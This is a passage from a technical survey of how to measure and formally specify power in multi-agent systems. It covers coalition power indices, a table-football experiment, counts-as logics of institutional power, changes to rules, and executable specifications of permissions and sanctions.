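where the sum runs over all coalitions S without agent i, |S| is the number of agents in S, and v is 1 for a winning coalition and 0 for a losing one.

In Skewed, a coalition needs agent 3 to pack and either agent 1 or agent 2 to print. The agents can arrive in six possible orders. In four of them, agent 3 arrives second or third and completes the team. In the other two, agent 3 arrives first, and the next agent completes the team, agent 1 in one order and agent 2 in the other. The scores are therefore 1/6 each for agents 1 and 2, and 2/3 for agent 3.

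The Banzhaf index counts the coalitions that an agent turns from losing to winning, regardless of order. Agent 3 does this for three coalitions: agent 1 alone, agent 2 alone, and the two together. Agents 1 and 2 each do it only for agent 3 alone. The paper's formula gives the raw counts, 1, 1 and 3, and its reported scores divide these by their total of five, giving 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5.

Dividing by the total loses some information. *Importance in systems with interval decisions* (2018) distinguishes the relative index from an absolute one, which counts an agent's swings as a share of all the coalitions it could join. Agent 3 could join four coalitions (the fourth is the empty one), so its absolute score is 3/4. This is the probability that finishing the job depends on agent 3's presence, if each of the other agents is available with a probability of one half.

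These are the scores for agents 1, 2 and 3 in the unequal test cases, including Funnel, in which all three agents can perform the first action, agents 1 and 2 the second, and agent 1 alone the third:

| Workflow | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 0.407, 0.296, 0.296 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Funnel | 0.454, 0.343, 0.204 | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
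| Skewed | 0.299, 0.299, 0.403 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.167, 0.167, 0.667 | 0.200, 0.200, 0.600 |

In both Bottleneck and Funnel, agent 1 can do the whole job alone and the other agents cannot finish it without agent 1. The coalition indices therefore give agent 1 the whole score in both cases and do not distinguish the two workflows. They also do not measure workload, so agents 2 and 3 score zero in Bottleneck even if they do all the picking and packing in practice.

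The coalition indices have a more serious blind spot when the agents are equal. If each of three agents can do every step of a three-step workflow alone, each scores 1/3 on both indices. If each can instead do only one step, different from the others', the scores are the same. Even the absolute Banzhaf score is 1/4 in both cases. Yet the first workflow can still finish after losing any two agents, while the second stops after losing one. An auditor should therefore also remove each agent in turn and check whether the rest can finish, which takes 20 checks for 20 agents.

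*InfluenceNet* (2025) explains that Banzhaf treats all coalitions as equally likely, while Shapley–Shubik treats all orders of joining as equally likely. The choice between the two indices depends on which assumption suits the system. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) describes another index, the J-power index, which gives one unit to each winning coalition that would lose if a particular member left, and splits the unit among all such members. For Skewed this gives 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, the same as Shapley–Shubik.

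Real agents rarely fit either assumption. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015), a study of an online voting platform used by Germany's Pirate Party, criticises both indices for assuming uniform voters and also measures power from past votes. A designer could do something similar with logs of a running workflow, but as the darts player example shows, what agents have done is not quite the same as what they are able to do.

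A winning coalition, in this sense, also may not be able to ensure the outcome. The owner and the broker form a winning coalition for the sale because together they can carry out every step, but the definition does not account for what the creditor might do meanwhile. It also assumes that the members will coordinate. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* studies situations where a coalition has a winning strategy but cannot use it because its members have no way of matching their choices. For example, if one agent has to pack either a red or a blue crate while another prints a red or a blue label, they can produce a matching pair, but without communication they may not.

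Designers who want guarantees can keep the indices and change the definition of winning. The code from uva-cci accepts any table of coalition values, so they could enter 1 only for coalitions that can force the outcome. They would first have to identify those coalitions with a tool based on a logic of strategic ability. *On Quantitative Analysis of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems* (Mu and Oren, 2026) starts from such a logic, a probabilistic temporal one, but uses it to measure how much causal responsibility an agent bears for an outcome.

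### The table-football experiment

Marino and colleagues modelled an attack in table football to test the measures on a more complicated example. The field has three zones (defence, midfield and attack), each divided into cells, and each player occupies one cell. The ball starts with a defender. Players can pass only to the next zone, and only attackers can score. A pass is more likely to succeed when more teammates are in the next zone. A failed pass ends the attack.

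With two defenders, five midfielders and three attackers, the pass from defence succeeds with a probability of 0.5, and the pass from midfield and the shot each succeed with a probability of 0.3. The full team therefore scores in 4.5 per cent of its attacks. Since success is uncertain, the coalition indices here use a coalition's probability of scoring instead of a win or loss.

The experiment covered four ordinary formations and two illegal ones, 1-1-1 and 4-4-4. These are the scores for one defender, one midfielder and one attacker:

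| Formation | Usability | Gatekeeper | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-5-3 | 0.306, 0.056, 0.037 | 0.250, 0.100, 0 | 0.165, 0.060, 0.123 |
| 4-4-2 | 0.153, 0.069, 0.056 | 0.125, 0.125, 0 | 0.052, 0.086, 0.224 |
| 3-5-2 | 0.204, 0.056, 0.056 | 0.167, 0.100, 0 | 0.081, 0.064, 0.219 |
| 4-3-3 | 0.153, 0.093, 0.037 | 0.125, 0.167, 0 | 0.054, 0.126, 0.135 |
| 1-1-1 | 0.611, 0.278, 0.111 | 0.500, 0.500, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |
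| 4-4-4 | 0.153, 0.069, 0.028 | 0.125, 0.125, 0 | 0.059, 0.091, 0.099 |

Banzhaf scores stay within about 0.013 of the Shapley–Shubik ones.

The usability column is less informative than it seems. In every formation, the defenders share a total of 0.611, the midfielders 0.278 and the attackers 0.111, divided equally among the players in each zone. The probabilities of passing and scoring do not affect these values. In the 1-1-1 formation, each player performs one indispensable action, yet the defender's usability score is more than five times the attacker's because the defender acts first. Attackers score zero on the gatekeeper index because no action follows a shot.

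Marino and colleagues conclude that the coalition indices identify the attackers as pivotal. This is true of most formations, especially 4-4-2 and 3-5-2, which have only two attackers. But in 2-5-3 the most powerful individual is a defender, because there are only two defenders and every attack has to begin with one. A better generalisation would be that the coalition indices give more power to players in zones with few players, with some additional weight on attackers.

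In a second version, two teams play each other, and an opponent can intercept a pass, which reverses the direction of play. The usability scores are identical to those without opponents, so a designer cannot use that index to learn how an adversary changes the balance of power.

Marino and colleagues report that power, as measured by the coalition scores, shifts towards midfield when the opposing formation is at least as defensive. They take this as a sign that attackers matter less against a strong defence. In their example, an attacker in a 4-3-3 team scores slightly more than a midfielder on Shapley–Shubik when there are no opponents (0.135 versus 0.126), but slightly less against a 3-5-2 team (0.075 versus 0.080).

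The five matches give this explanation only limited support. In a 4-3-3, a midfielder outscores an attacker even against a 2-5-3, which has two defenders (0.074 to 0.067). The midfielder's lead is widest against four defenders, but it is narrower against three than against two. In a 2-5-3, attackers stay well ahead of midfielders even against four defenders. The shift could have as much to do with the contest in midfield as with the defence. To separate the two effects, one would keep a team's formation fixed and vary only the number of opposing defenders.

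The paper also uses Lorenz curves, which economists use for income, to compare how unequally each measure distributes power. Each curve includes one representative player per position, so a position with five players counts the same as a position with two. A designer who wants to know how concentrated power is among all agents would need to plot every agent separately.

### Computing cost

Marino and colleagues timed the four measures on the two-team game, raising the total number of players from 6 to 20 in steps of two. They ran each calculation ten times on a MacBook Pro with an M4 chip, after two warm-up runs. The usability and gatekeeper indices took about a second at every size. The time for the coalition indices grew exponentially and reached tens of seconds at 20 players.

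This is because the number of coalitions doubles with each additional agent. Six agents can form 64 coalitions (counting the empty one), 20 can form about a million, and 30 about a billion. Marino and colleagues conclude that this makes the coalition indices unsuitable for real organisations, whose workflows tend to be much larger.

Measuring power takes less computation when many agents are interchangeable. In the football model, it matters only how many of a team's four defenders belong to a coalition, not which ones. If both teams play 4-3-3, a program needs to evaluate 6,400 combinations of headcounts instead of a million coalitions. When the agents differ, the designer can estimate the indices, for example by sampling random orders in which agents join a coalition for the Shapley–Shubik index. *InfluenceNet* uses AI models to predict both indices.

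The timing test also understates how long the usability index can take to compute, because it added players without making the process more complicated. The index requires a list of all firing sequences, and their number grows quickly when tasks can run in parallel. Ten tasks that can happen in any order have more than 3.6 million complete sequences, even if a single agent performs them all.

Before doing any of this analysis, a designer should check that the final marking represents success. Marino and colleagues warn that the coalition indices become hard to apply when success depends on complex side effects outside the process model. If the warehouse's goal is to satisfy the customer but its net ends at "crate loaded", the indices measure only power over loading crates.

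## Stating who has institutional power and how it is exercised

The Petri net for a warehouse shows who can load a crate, but not who owns it afterwards. To model institutional power, a designer has to state whose act changes which institutional fact, and under what conditions. Most formal accounts start from Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C". They differ on what "counts as" means, how exceptions work and whether the rules can change.

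### The conditional of Jones and Sergot

The standard starting point is *A Formal Characterisation of Institutionalised Power*, which Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published in 1996. *The Technical Contribution of Marek Sergot*, by Barker, Jones and colleagues, describes it as the first analysis of counts-as in modal logic, the branch of logic that handles expressions such as "it is obligatory that".

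The basic formula is A ⇒ₛ B, which means that A counts as B in institution s. Because powers belong to agents, Jones and Sergot combine it with an operator Eₓ, "agent x brings it about that". Agent x has a power if

EₓA ⇒ₛ EₓB

When an agent x brings about A, this counts in the institution s as x bringing about B. For the committee chair, A is the mallet hitting the table and B is the meeting being closed.

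Logicians have proposed several sets of principles for the E operator. Governatori and Rotolo list the usual ones in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*. If x brings about A, then A is true. No agent brings about what would be true whatever happened. An agent who brings about A and brings about B also brings about both together.

The counts-as conditional has principles of its own:

- If A counts as B and A counts as C, then A counts as "B and C".
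- If A counts as C and B counts as C, then "A or B" counts as C.
- If A counts as B, it does not follow that A counts as "B or D".
- If A counts as B in s, and A is true, then s recognises B. The formula for this is DₛB.

"If A then B" implies "if A then B or D", but "A counts as B" does not imply "A counts as B or D". Sileno, Boer and van Engers, in *Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, quote Jones and Sergot's example of a person who marries a couple by saying "I pronounce you man and wife". It would be bizarre to conclude that these words also count as guaranteeing that either the couple are married or Nixon is impeached.

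Suppose that a university's rules empower the head of a department to order goods by signing a purchase form. Let h be the head and u the university. Let "signed" mean that the form for a £400 printer bears a signature, and "owes" that the university has a duty to pay the supplier £400. The power is then

Eₕ(signed) ⇒ᵤ Eₕ(owes)

When the head signs, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Eₕ(signed) is true, because the head has brought it about that the form is signed.
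2. By the rule and the last principle in the list, DᵤEₕ(owes). The university recognises the head as having created the duty.
3. Whatever an agent brings about is true, so Dᵤ(owes). The university recognises the duty itself.

The university now has a duty to pay, but it might still not pay. The derivation does not depend on whether the head has permission to spend. If the head had promised the dean to buy nothing until April, signing before then would still create the debt, but it would break the promise. If a clerk signs instead, no rule applies, so nobody owes anything.

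The subscript on D matters when institutions disagree. A court recognises the debt only if a rule of the legal system also makes the signature count. The designer can therefore represent an order that binds the university under its own rules but not in law, or the reverse.

The operator E does not specify how an agent brings about a result. Sergot warns that the formula for "a brings it about that the car is parked" does not mean that a parks the car, since a might bring this about in another way, even unintentionally. Similarly, Eₕ(signed) may be true if the head tells an assistant to use the signature stamp. Two agents can also each bring about the same result. Some versions of the logic do not distinguish making something true from keeping it true, so Sergot adds markers for the state before and after an act. The designer can then specify that the form was unsigned before the head acted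 and signed afterwards.

Logicians also disagree about D. In Jones and Sergot's version, s recognises every logical consequence of what it recognises, so step 3 follows automatically. Governatori and Rotolo read DₛA as "A is an institutional fact in s", and object that "somebody made a bid or drank some water" should not become an institutional fact whenever somebody makes a bid. They block that inference and restore step 3 with a separate axiom. Their reading is better for a register of institutional facts that an auditor will inspect, but Jones and Sergot's makes it easier to work out what follows from the register.

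### Counts-as rules as definitions

Sileno and colleagues distinguish "bikes count as vehicles" from "raising a hand counts as making a bid". The first classifies something that already exists, while the second seems to create a new fact. A practical test is whether the institutional fact outlasts its basis. A bid still stands after the bidder's hand comes down, and the university still owes £400 after somebody shreds the form.

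Davide Grossi and colleagues take classification as the basic idea behind counts-as. In *On the Logic of Constitutive Rules*, Grossi, Meyer and Dignum distinguish three readings of counts-as, which range from classification within a context to a full constitutive rule. The simplest formula is [s](A → B), "in s, if A then B". As Herzig and colleagues explain, with this formula alone, anything would count as any logical truth, since "if A then B" holds for any A when B cannot be false. Grossi and colleagues therefore also require that "if A then B" not already hold universally, so that the institution has to contribute something.

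A park may, for example, ban vehicles. Bikes are conveyances for people or goods as a matter of general fact, and under the park's rules such conveyances count as vehicles. Bikes therefore count as vehicles in the park, so the ban covers them. "Vehicle" is a middle term, and the park authority can change what counts as a vehicle without rewriting the ban.

Grossi, Dignum and Meyer (2007), in *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures*, present a method for specifying software. The designer keeps one vocabulary for institutional terms and another for what the system physically does, and connects them with bridge rules. In their example, a public web service must not discriminate by citizenship. The designer specifies that accepting a requester who is Dutch and rejecting one who is not counts as discriminating. Two more bridge rules make sending message 33 count as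 acceptance and sending message 38 count as rejection. A program that sends message 33 to Dutch requesters and message 38 to everyone else therefore violates the norm, although nobody wrote a rule against that combination of messages.

The method can also expose a bad translation. Suppose a designer makes receiving a payment of €10 count as discriminating. Together with the general description of discrimination, this implies that a Dutch requester who pays is accepted and any other requester who pays is not. These odd consequences show that receiving a payment is not a way of discriminating.

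If a designer replaces the bridge rules but keeps the institutional vocabulary, the result is a different institution with the same abstract norms. For example, if the university moves from ink to electronic approval, the designer has to redefine "signed" but can keep the rules about debts and budgets.

Definitions of states cannot explain how a signature creates a debt that persists. Grossi and colleagues therefore classify acts as well as states, and describe the results of each act separately. Sileno and colleagues argue that neither a logical conditional nor a causal link fully captures the relation between brute and institutional facts. Their extended Petri nets have transitions for changes and a separate kind of connection for classifications, so they suit a designer who already has a Petri net of the workflow.

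They also adopt a refinement by the philosopher Frank Hindriks, who separates the conditions for applying an institutional term from the practical significance of the resulting status. For example, one rule makes a signed form a purchase order, and another gives the supplier a claim to payment when there is a purchase order. If a designer writes only the first rule, the form counts as a purchase order but nothing follows from that status.

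### Exceptions that defeat the effect

Most powers have exceptions. Governatori and Rotolo give the example of an auction in which a raised hand counts as a bid unless the person is also scratching his head. Such rules are defeasible, meaning that they support a conclusion unless something defeats it.

Jones and Sergot's conditional accommodates this only in part. As desired, "raising a hand counts as a bid" does not imply "raising a hand and scratching one's head counts as a bid". But a man who does both has still raised his hand, so the principle that leads from a true A to DₛB still produces a bid, unless the designer writes the exception into the rule or restricts the principle. Governatori, Rotolo and their collaborators restricted it in earlier work.

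Governatori and Rotolo use defeasible logic in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*. Defeasible logic is a rule language designed for efficient computation. It has strict rules, which always apply, and defeasible rules, which apply unless contrary evidence prevails. A third kind, called a defeater, can block a conclusion but never support one. The designer also states which rules take priority over others.

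The head of department's power might then consist of three defeasible rules:

- r1: if the head signs, the university owes the price.
- r2: if the head signs and the price exceeds £10,000, the university does not owe it.
- r3: if the head signs and the purchase is an urgent repair, the university owes the price.

Rule r2 has priority over r1, and r3 over r2. To prove that the university owes the price, at least one applicable rule must support the debt, and a stronger applicable rule must defeat each applicable rule against it. No strict rule may prove the opposite. For the £400 printer, only r1 applies, so the university owes the money. For a £15,000 carpet, r2 also applies and defeats r1. For a £15,000 repair to a burst boiler, r3 defeats r2, so the university owes the money.

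If the designer forgot to rank r1 and r2, the program could prove neither that the university owes the money for the carpet nor that it does not. A designer can use a defeater to create a similar gap deliberately. For example, if a form looks altered, a defeater could block the conclusion that the university owes the money without proving that it does not, leaving a person to decide.

This approach needs much less computation than the conditional logics behind it. Governatori and Rotolo show that a program can derive all the conclusions of a set of rules in time proportional to the size of the set. However, a rule about "any head" must first become a separate rule for each head, so the set may be larger than the policy text.

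Governatori and Rotolo's *A Computational Framework for Non-Monotonic Agency, Institutionalised Power and Multi-Agent Systems* also covers one agent acting for another. In its example, agent i raises a hand and proclaims that j makes the offer, and a rule makes this count as j's bid. On its own, that rule would let anybody bid with anybody else's money, so in a real auction it also needs the condition that j has authorised i.

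A defeated effect is different from a cancelled one. If the signature turns out to be a forgery, the debt never existed, but if the university cancels a valid order, the debt existed until the cancellation. Basic defeasible logic does not represent time, so a designer who needs to represent this difference has to add dates.

### Separating physical causes from counting-as

The dynamic logic of Herzig and colleagues, introduced earlier, models how physical acts have institutional effects. It relies on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's observation that "by" can express a causal relation, as in "Jack kills Joe by shooting him", or one based on rules, as in "a player wins at chess by checkmating the opponent". The logic represents the two relations separately and makes every counts-as rule depend on a role.

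The model is a list of physical and institutional facts, each true or false. Agents can change only physical facts directly. When an agent acts, the program first applies the physical consequences. It then looks up the agent's roles and applies whatever the act counts as in those roles. A role is an institutional fact, so agents can gain and lose roles as the model runs.

The main example concerns two farmers, a policeman, the head of a water authority and three basins, one of which supplies a town's drinking water. A farmer whose field is connected to a basin is able to pump from it. If the policeman puts up a prohibition sign at the basin, this counts as withdrawing every farmer's permission. The pipes still work, so the farmers are still able to pump in breach of the prohibition. If a farmer put up an identical sign, nobody's permission would change. Under the causal rules, pumping from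 basin 1 also lowers the water in nearby basin 2.

The logic makes it easy to record the ingredients of a valid act separately:

- The agent holds the role r.
- In role r, act α counts as changing a certain institutional fact.
- The agent is physically able to perform α.

The role and the counts-as rule together make up institutional power as defined at the beginning. Herzig and colleagues' formal definition also requires the ability, so a head of department with no access to the forms has no power to place an order. Their definition also gives every agent the power to achieve any institutional fact that already holds. For example, everyone has the power to make a married couple married. An auditor who needs to find powers that agents lack the ability to exercise should query the role and the rule directly and ignore facts that already hold.

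An agent who holds several roles acts in all of them at once, so the head cannot sign the same form only as a private customer. The designer would have to treat a private order as a different physical act. A physical act also cannot make a fact true in one role and false in another, even if different people hold the roles. Counts-as rules do not chain automatically. If signing counts as placing an order, and placing an order counts as creating a debt, the designer still has to add a rule that signing counts as creating a debt. Logicians dispute whether chaining should be automatic.

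Deciding whether a formula of this logic can be true is NP-complete, so it is no harder in the worst case than for propositional logic. The problem becomes PSPACE-complete when the language can also express choices between actions, which is useful for asking what an agent could achieve through a series of acts. Herzig and colleagues prove that such a series never needs to repeat an act, provided that the acts are ordered so that the agent gains any necessary ability before using it and loses it only afterwards.

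### Power as the capacity to change norms

The policeman's sign changes what farmers are permitted to do. Several researchers, following Hohfeld, define power by this kind of effect. A catalogue of everyone's duties and permissions at one moment does not include such powers. Sergot counts this omission among the main shortcomings of the theory of normative positions, a well-developed method for generating such catalogues.

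*A Model of Normative Power* (2010), by Oren, Luck and Miles, presents a model that records who can create, delete or modify which norms. An entry called "mandators" identifies the holders of each power. Jones and colleagues object that the model does not explain what "able to exercise the power" means. They add that Oren and colleagues refer to the tradition that began with Hohfeld but use none of its analyses.

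In a closed system, where the software determines the outcome, the running system can supply the missing explanation. If the software changes a student's duties whenever a professor issues a certain command, then being able to exercise the power means that the command will work. In an open system, this explanation again confuses power with ability, because an intruder with a professor's password can issue the same command. The objection therefore holds for open systems, but the remedy is fairly small. Besides the holder and the norm, the record should include the institution, the act that exercises the power and the conditions under which that act is valid.

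In *Dynamic Logic of Legal Competences* (2021), Huimin Dong and Olivier Roy adapt a logic designed to describe how announcements change what people know, and use it to describe how legal acts change what people must and may do. They apply it to a case from German contract law to show that a person can be legally able to perform an act without being legally permitted to do so. A designer can also use the logic to compute the effects of a legal act in advance, by translating statements about those effects into statements about the norms that hold before the act.

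In *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights* (2020), Réka Markovich connects powers with claims. If somebody breaches a duty owed to another person, the holder of the claim gains the power to start legal proceedings. On this account, the head's signature gives the supplier a claim to £400 and, if the university doesn't pay, the power to start a process that may end in a court order.

Counts-as accounts and norm-changing accounts often describe the same power, the first by identifying the act that exercises it and the second by identifying the duties and permissions that the act alters. They give different results for a status with no normative consequences. If a university awards an honorary title that carries no rights or duties, it has changed an institutional fact, but a model that records only norms will show no change. Such cases are rare in working systems, and an unexpected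 one may mean that the designer forgot to specify the rights or duties that the status should carry.

### Where powers come from

The head of department gets the power to sign by being appointed. In the logic of Herzig and colleagues, an appointment is an ordinary counts-as rule that gives someone a role. For example, the vice-chancellor's issuing a letter of appointment counts as making the recipient head. The university's council appointed the vice-chancellor in a similar way. Oren and colleagues' model allows the same kind of chain because it includes powers that modify other powers.

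A person can confer a power without having it. The vice-chancellor may have no power to sign the history department's orders but can still appoint somebody who has that power. Governatori and Rotolo likewise allow a representative to do something that the person represented could not do directly.

In any finite model, the chain of powers has to stop at roles and rules that the designer writes in at the start. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that in a legal system the chain ends in a rule that exists because officials in fact use it to identify valid law, not because a further power created it. Not every legal scholar would look to practice in this way. Sileno and colleagues cite Corrado Roversi's contrast between the view that an institution's rules exist only as part of the practice they make possible and the view, common among lawyers, that the rules can exist before the practice.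 A designer can leave this dispute open, but should mark the starting rules as assumptions, because nobody can establish by auditing the model that anyone had the authority to make them.

The designer also has to decide what happens to a conferred power when the person who conferred it leaves office. If the vice-chancellor resigns, the head normally stays in post. This is the default in the logic of Herzig and colleagues, because a role lasts until some act counts as removing it. But a temporary deputy's power might end when the head leaves, and the designer would then have to specify this effect for each act that removes a head.

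### Changing the rules of change

Herzig and colleagues acknowledge that their counts-as rules are fixed, whereas real institutions pass new laws and repeal old ones. Changing a rule is itself an exercise of power, and the change may affect whether that exercise was valid. *When Do Rule Changes Count-as Legal Rule Changes?*, by King, Dignum and Jonker, presents a framework for these cases.

They give each rule a name and record when it is active. An act can count as activating or deactivating a rule at some time in the past, present or future. Each successful change creates a new version of the institution, with its own history from the beginning. The program can then compare people's obligations last Monday under the old version with their obligations that day under the new one.

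Legislators can pass a rule that later removes their own power to change the rules. Suppose Ada and Bertrand can change the rules by both voting for a change, provided that neither of them is a criminal. They pass a rule that anyone found guilty becomes a criminal, and Bertrand is then found guilty. When the two vote to repeal the rule, the vote has no effect because Bertrand is now a criminal.

Retroactive changes are harder. In another of King and colleagues' examples, a monarch makes a law that all fences must be white, and parliament then repeals the monarch's power to make laws, starting from a date before that law was made. The law no longer has a basis, so the duty to paint fences disappears. A designer who permits such changes has to recompute everything that depended on the repealed power.

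A contradiction arises if parliament votes to repeal its own power to repeal rules and backdates the repeal to before the vote. If the repeal succeeded, parliament would have had no power to pass it, so it would not have succeeded. In the framework, the repeal fails and parliament keeps its power. A repeal that took effect only after the vote would avoid the contradiction.

To reach such results, the program looks for complete histories that are consistent with their own rule changes. There may be several, because a history in which a valid vote has no effect can also be consistent. King and colleagues prefer histories in which as many changes as possible succeed, with priority given to earlier changes. They prove that a preferred history always exists, but not that it is unique.

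Their longest example concerns British tax on residents with partnerships in places such as Jersey. After several changes, the government tries to replace the current tax rule retroactively with an earlier, stricter one. A condition based on the European Convention on Human Rights blocks any change that would retroactively put people in breach, and in the model, a new tax duty in the past counts as such a breach. The government makes the replacement in two separate acts, deactivating the current rule and activating the earlier one. The deactivation succeeds because it puts nobody in breach, but the activation fails, which leaves the country with no rule for this tax. Designers should therefore make a replacement a single act that either succeeds or fails as a whole.

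### Choosing a formalism

Few projects need all of these features. A designer can also combine accounts, for example by analysing a power with Jones and Sergot's conditional and then implementing it in defeasible logic.

| What the designer needs | Suitable account | What the designer must watch |
|---|---|---|
| To analyse exactly which act has which effect, perhaps in several institutions | Jones and Sergot | "Brings it about" does not identify the physical act, and exceptions need extra care |
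| To connect a policy's abstract terms to system events, and to change the connection later | Grossi and colleagues | Lasting effects need separate rules about the results of acts |
| To compute effects quickly when rules have many exceptions | Governatori and Rotolo | Conflicting rules need priorities, and cancellations need dates |
| To track roles, powers and physical abilities together | Herzig and colleagues | Counts-as rules are fixed, and agents act in all their roles at once |
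| To list who can create or change norms | Oren and colleagues | The list needs the act that exercises each power and its conditions |
| To work out how a legal act would change duties and permissions | Dong and Roy | A status without normative consequences needs its own entry |
| To let agents amend the rules, including retroactively | King and colleagues | Past acts may lose their basis, and replacements can half-succeed |

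## Adding permissions, duties and sanctions to the specification

A model of institutional power can show that the head of department's signature creates a debt. The designer still has to specify whether the head had permission to sign, who must pay, and what happens if nobody does. Artikis and colleagues build such a specification in four levels:

1. Physical capability: what each agent is practically able to do.
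2. Institutional power: whose acts take institutional effect, and when.
3. Permission, prohibition and obligation: what the norms allow and require.
4. Sanctions and enforcement: which misbehaviour counts against an agent, and what penalty follows.

All four levels refer only to events that an outsider can observe, so a program given a starting state and a record of events can work out every agent's powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions at any moment.

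### A bid in the contract net

The example is the contract-net protocol, a well-studied procedure for assigning tasks through bidding. Explorers map oil deposits and sell the data to cartographers. A cartographer calls for bids to explore a region, and explorers answer before a deadline. The cartographer can then award the task to one bidder and reject the rest, reject everyone, or call for bids again. The winner must report its results, and the cartographer must then pay.

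In this model, every agent can send any message at any time, so a bid is always possible. An explorer has the power to bid when four conditions hold:

- The cartographer has made a valid call to that explorer in the current round.
- The task in the bid is similar enough to the task in the call. An explorer might answer a call to map the UK with an offer to map Wales.
- The bidding deadline has not passed.
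- The explorer has not already made a valid bid in this round.

An agent has a power only if some rule grants it. Powers also depend on one another. A valid call gives explorers the power to bid, a valid bid gives the cartographer the power to award the task once the deadline passes, and a valid award leads to a duty to report.

For simplicity, Artikis and colleagues give agents permission to do exactly what they have the power to do. The consequences for a bid are as follows:

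| The bid is | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The explorer can send a message | There is no bid to judge |
| Valid | All four conditions hold | The message arrives, but the cartographer gains no power to award the task to that explorer |
| Permitted | The same four conditions hold | The explorer has broken a rule, but receives no sanction, because sanctions here apply only to unfulfilled duties |

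In a sample run, one explorer bids before the deadline and another bids after it. The late bid changes nobody's powers. The cartographer then issues a new call, and the first explorer bids again and wins, but never reports any results. When the reporting deadline passes, its duty ends and a sanction begins. The sanction is only recorded, since the example attaches no penalty to it.

### Why power and permission need separate rules

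Artikis and colleagues suggest other ways to write the permissions. The specification could permit the cartographer to make only one call while still treating further calls as valid, or it could permit explorers to bid at any time, although bids at the wrong time would have no effect.

Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, give a fuller example based on NetBill, a protocol for selling digital goods. A merchant quotes a price, and the consumer creates a contract by accepting it. A merchant has permission to send a quote if the consumer has asked for one, or if the merchant has so far sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. Artikis and Sergot combine this rule with two alternative rules about power:

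- If merchants have the power to quote to any consumer, an eleventh unsolicited quote breaks a rule but is valid. The consumer can accept it and hold the merchant to the contract, and the merchant faces a fine.
- If merchants have the power to quote only when a consumer has asked, the first ten unsolicited quotes are allowed but have no legal effect. They are just advertising.

Both versions make sense, because the first protects consumers who rely on a quote and the second ensures that every contract begins with a consumer's request. A merchant who quotes without permission should face consequences, but others can rely on the quote only if the merchant had the power to make it. An institution can have good reasons to treat permission and power differently, as the Church does with its former priests.

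Having a power does not imply a duty to use it either. In a sample run of NetBill, two agents apply to become consumers, and the authority that assigns roles has the power to admit both. It admits only one, which breaks no rule.

### Blocking, voiding and punishing

Suppose merchants are flooding consumers with quotes. The platform could block the excess quotes by refusing to transmit them, which changes what merchants are able to do. It could void them, so that they arrive but nobody can accept them, which changes the merchants' power. Or it could leave them valid but fine the sender. Blocking and voiding are both forms of regimentation.

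Blocking is the best response when an act does harm as soon as someone performs it. Unlike voiding, it keeps the consumer's inbox clear. But the software must control every channel and check the condition in advance. Blocking also rules out justified exceptions, and Artikis and Sergot add that rigid systems may discourage agents from joining. Since a blocking device can fail, the designer still needs a rule for any quote that gets through.

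Voiding an act works when the harm lies in its institutional effect. For example, a late bid does no harm if it cannot win. Voiding does much less about physical effects. Declaring the insolvent broker's sales void does not return the Lego. Voiding also shifts the risk to whoever relied on the act, so other agents should be able to check the conditions that make an act void. In NetBill, a consumer can no longer accept a quote once the sender stops being a merchant, even if the quote has not expired. Artikis and Sergot therefore give merchants the power to resign only when they have no open quotes and no undelivered goods.

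Punishment is more suitable when others need to rely on the act, when the relevant facts emerge only later, or when breaking the rule may turn out to be harmless. For example, a NetBill consumer who accepts a quote without being able to afford it creates a valid contract but breaks a rule. The breach has no consequences if the consumer finds the money in time, but otherwise the consumer loses its role. A consumer who had the money when accepting but then failed to pay gets only a temporary suspension.

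In the sample run, one agent agrees to buy a book for 23 without having the funds. It tries to resign as a consumer, but the resignation is invalid because it still owes money. It then sends a payment order for 13, which does not discharge the debt, and loses its role at the deadline.

Penalties need as much care as prohibitions. A merchant is fined for each unsolicited quote it sends to one consumer beyond the tenth. The fine comes out of the merchant's balance, or out of its overdraft with interest. Artikis and Sergot point out that a merchant with no available funds pays nothing. Under their formulas, a merchant whose overdraft covers the fine but not the interest also pays nothing, a case they do not mention. To deal with insolvent merchants, they suspend any merchant that has sent one consumer 100 unsolicited quotes. A suspended merchant has no power to quote until the count falls, so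 any quotes it sends before then are void.

An expelled consumer loses its role and any unfulfilled duties attached to that role, whereas a suspended consumer keeps those duties. The designer should make sure that expelling a debtor does not cancel its other debts.

### Running and checking the specification

Artikis and colleagues wrote the contract-net specification in two languages, C+ and the Event Calculus. In C+, rules define a network of states and the transitions between them. A program called the Causal Calculator translates questions about this network into propositional logic and passes them to a solver. In the Event Calculus, rules specify which events make facts start or stop being true. They ran this version in the logic programming language Prolog.

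The Causal Calculator can answer three kinds of question. Artikis and colleagues tested it with one cartographer, three explorers, one task and at most two rounds:

- **Prediction** works forwards from known events. After all three explorers had bid and the deadline had passed, could the cartographer reject the first explorer? It could, and it would then still have the power to award the task to either of the others or to reject them, but not to issue a new call.
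- **Planning** looks for events that lead to a given state. How could the cartographer come to have permission to reject a bid, but no duty to do so, within three steps? The program found three ways, one for each explorer: a call, a bid and the deadline.
- **Postdiction** works backwards. The cartographer initially had permission to call for a bid from the third explorer, and one step later had the power to award the task to the first. The program inferred that the first explorer had already made a valid bid and that the step was the deadline. The second explorer might or might not have had the power to bid beforehand.

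Planning can also show that something never happens. With n explorers and r rounds, the longest possible run has 2nr + r + n + 5 steps, or 22 in this test, so if the program finds no route to a bad state within 22 steps, none exists. The program found no state in which an agent had a power without the matching permission, and none in which an explorer had a duty to report on a task it had not won.

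Artikis and colleagues also proved both properties by hand, without fixing the number of explorers. Each proof is short because the property follows almost directly from one rule. The method would be more useful for properties that depend on several rules together, such as whether every failure to report leads to a sanction.

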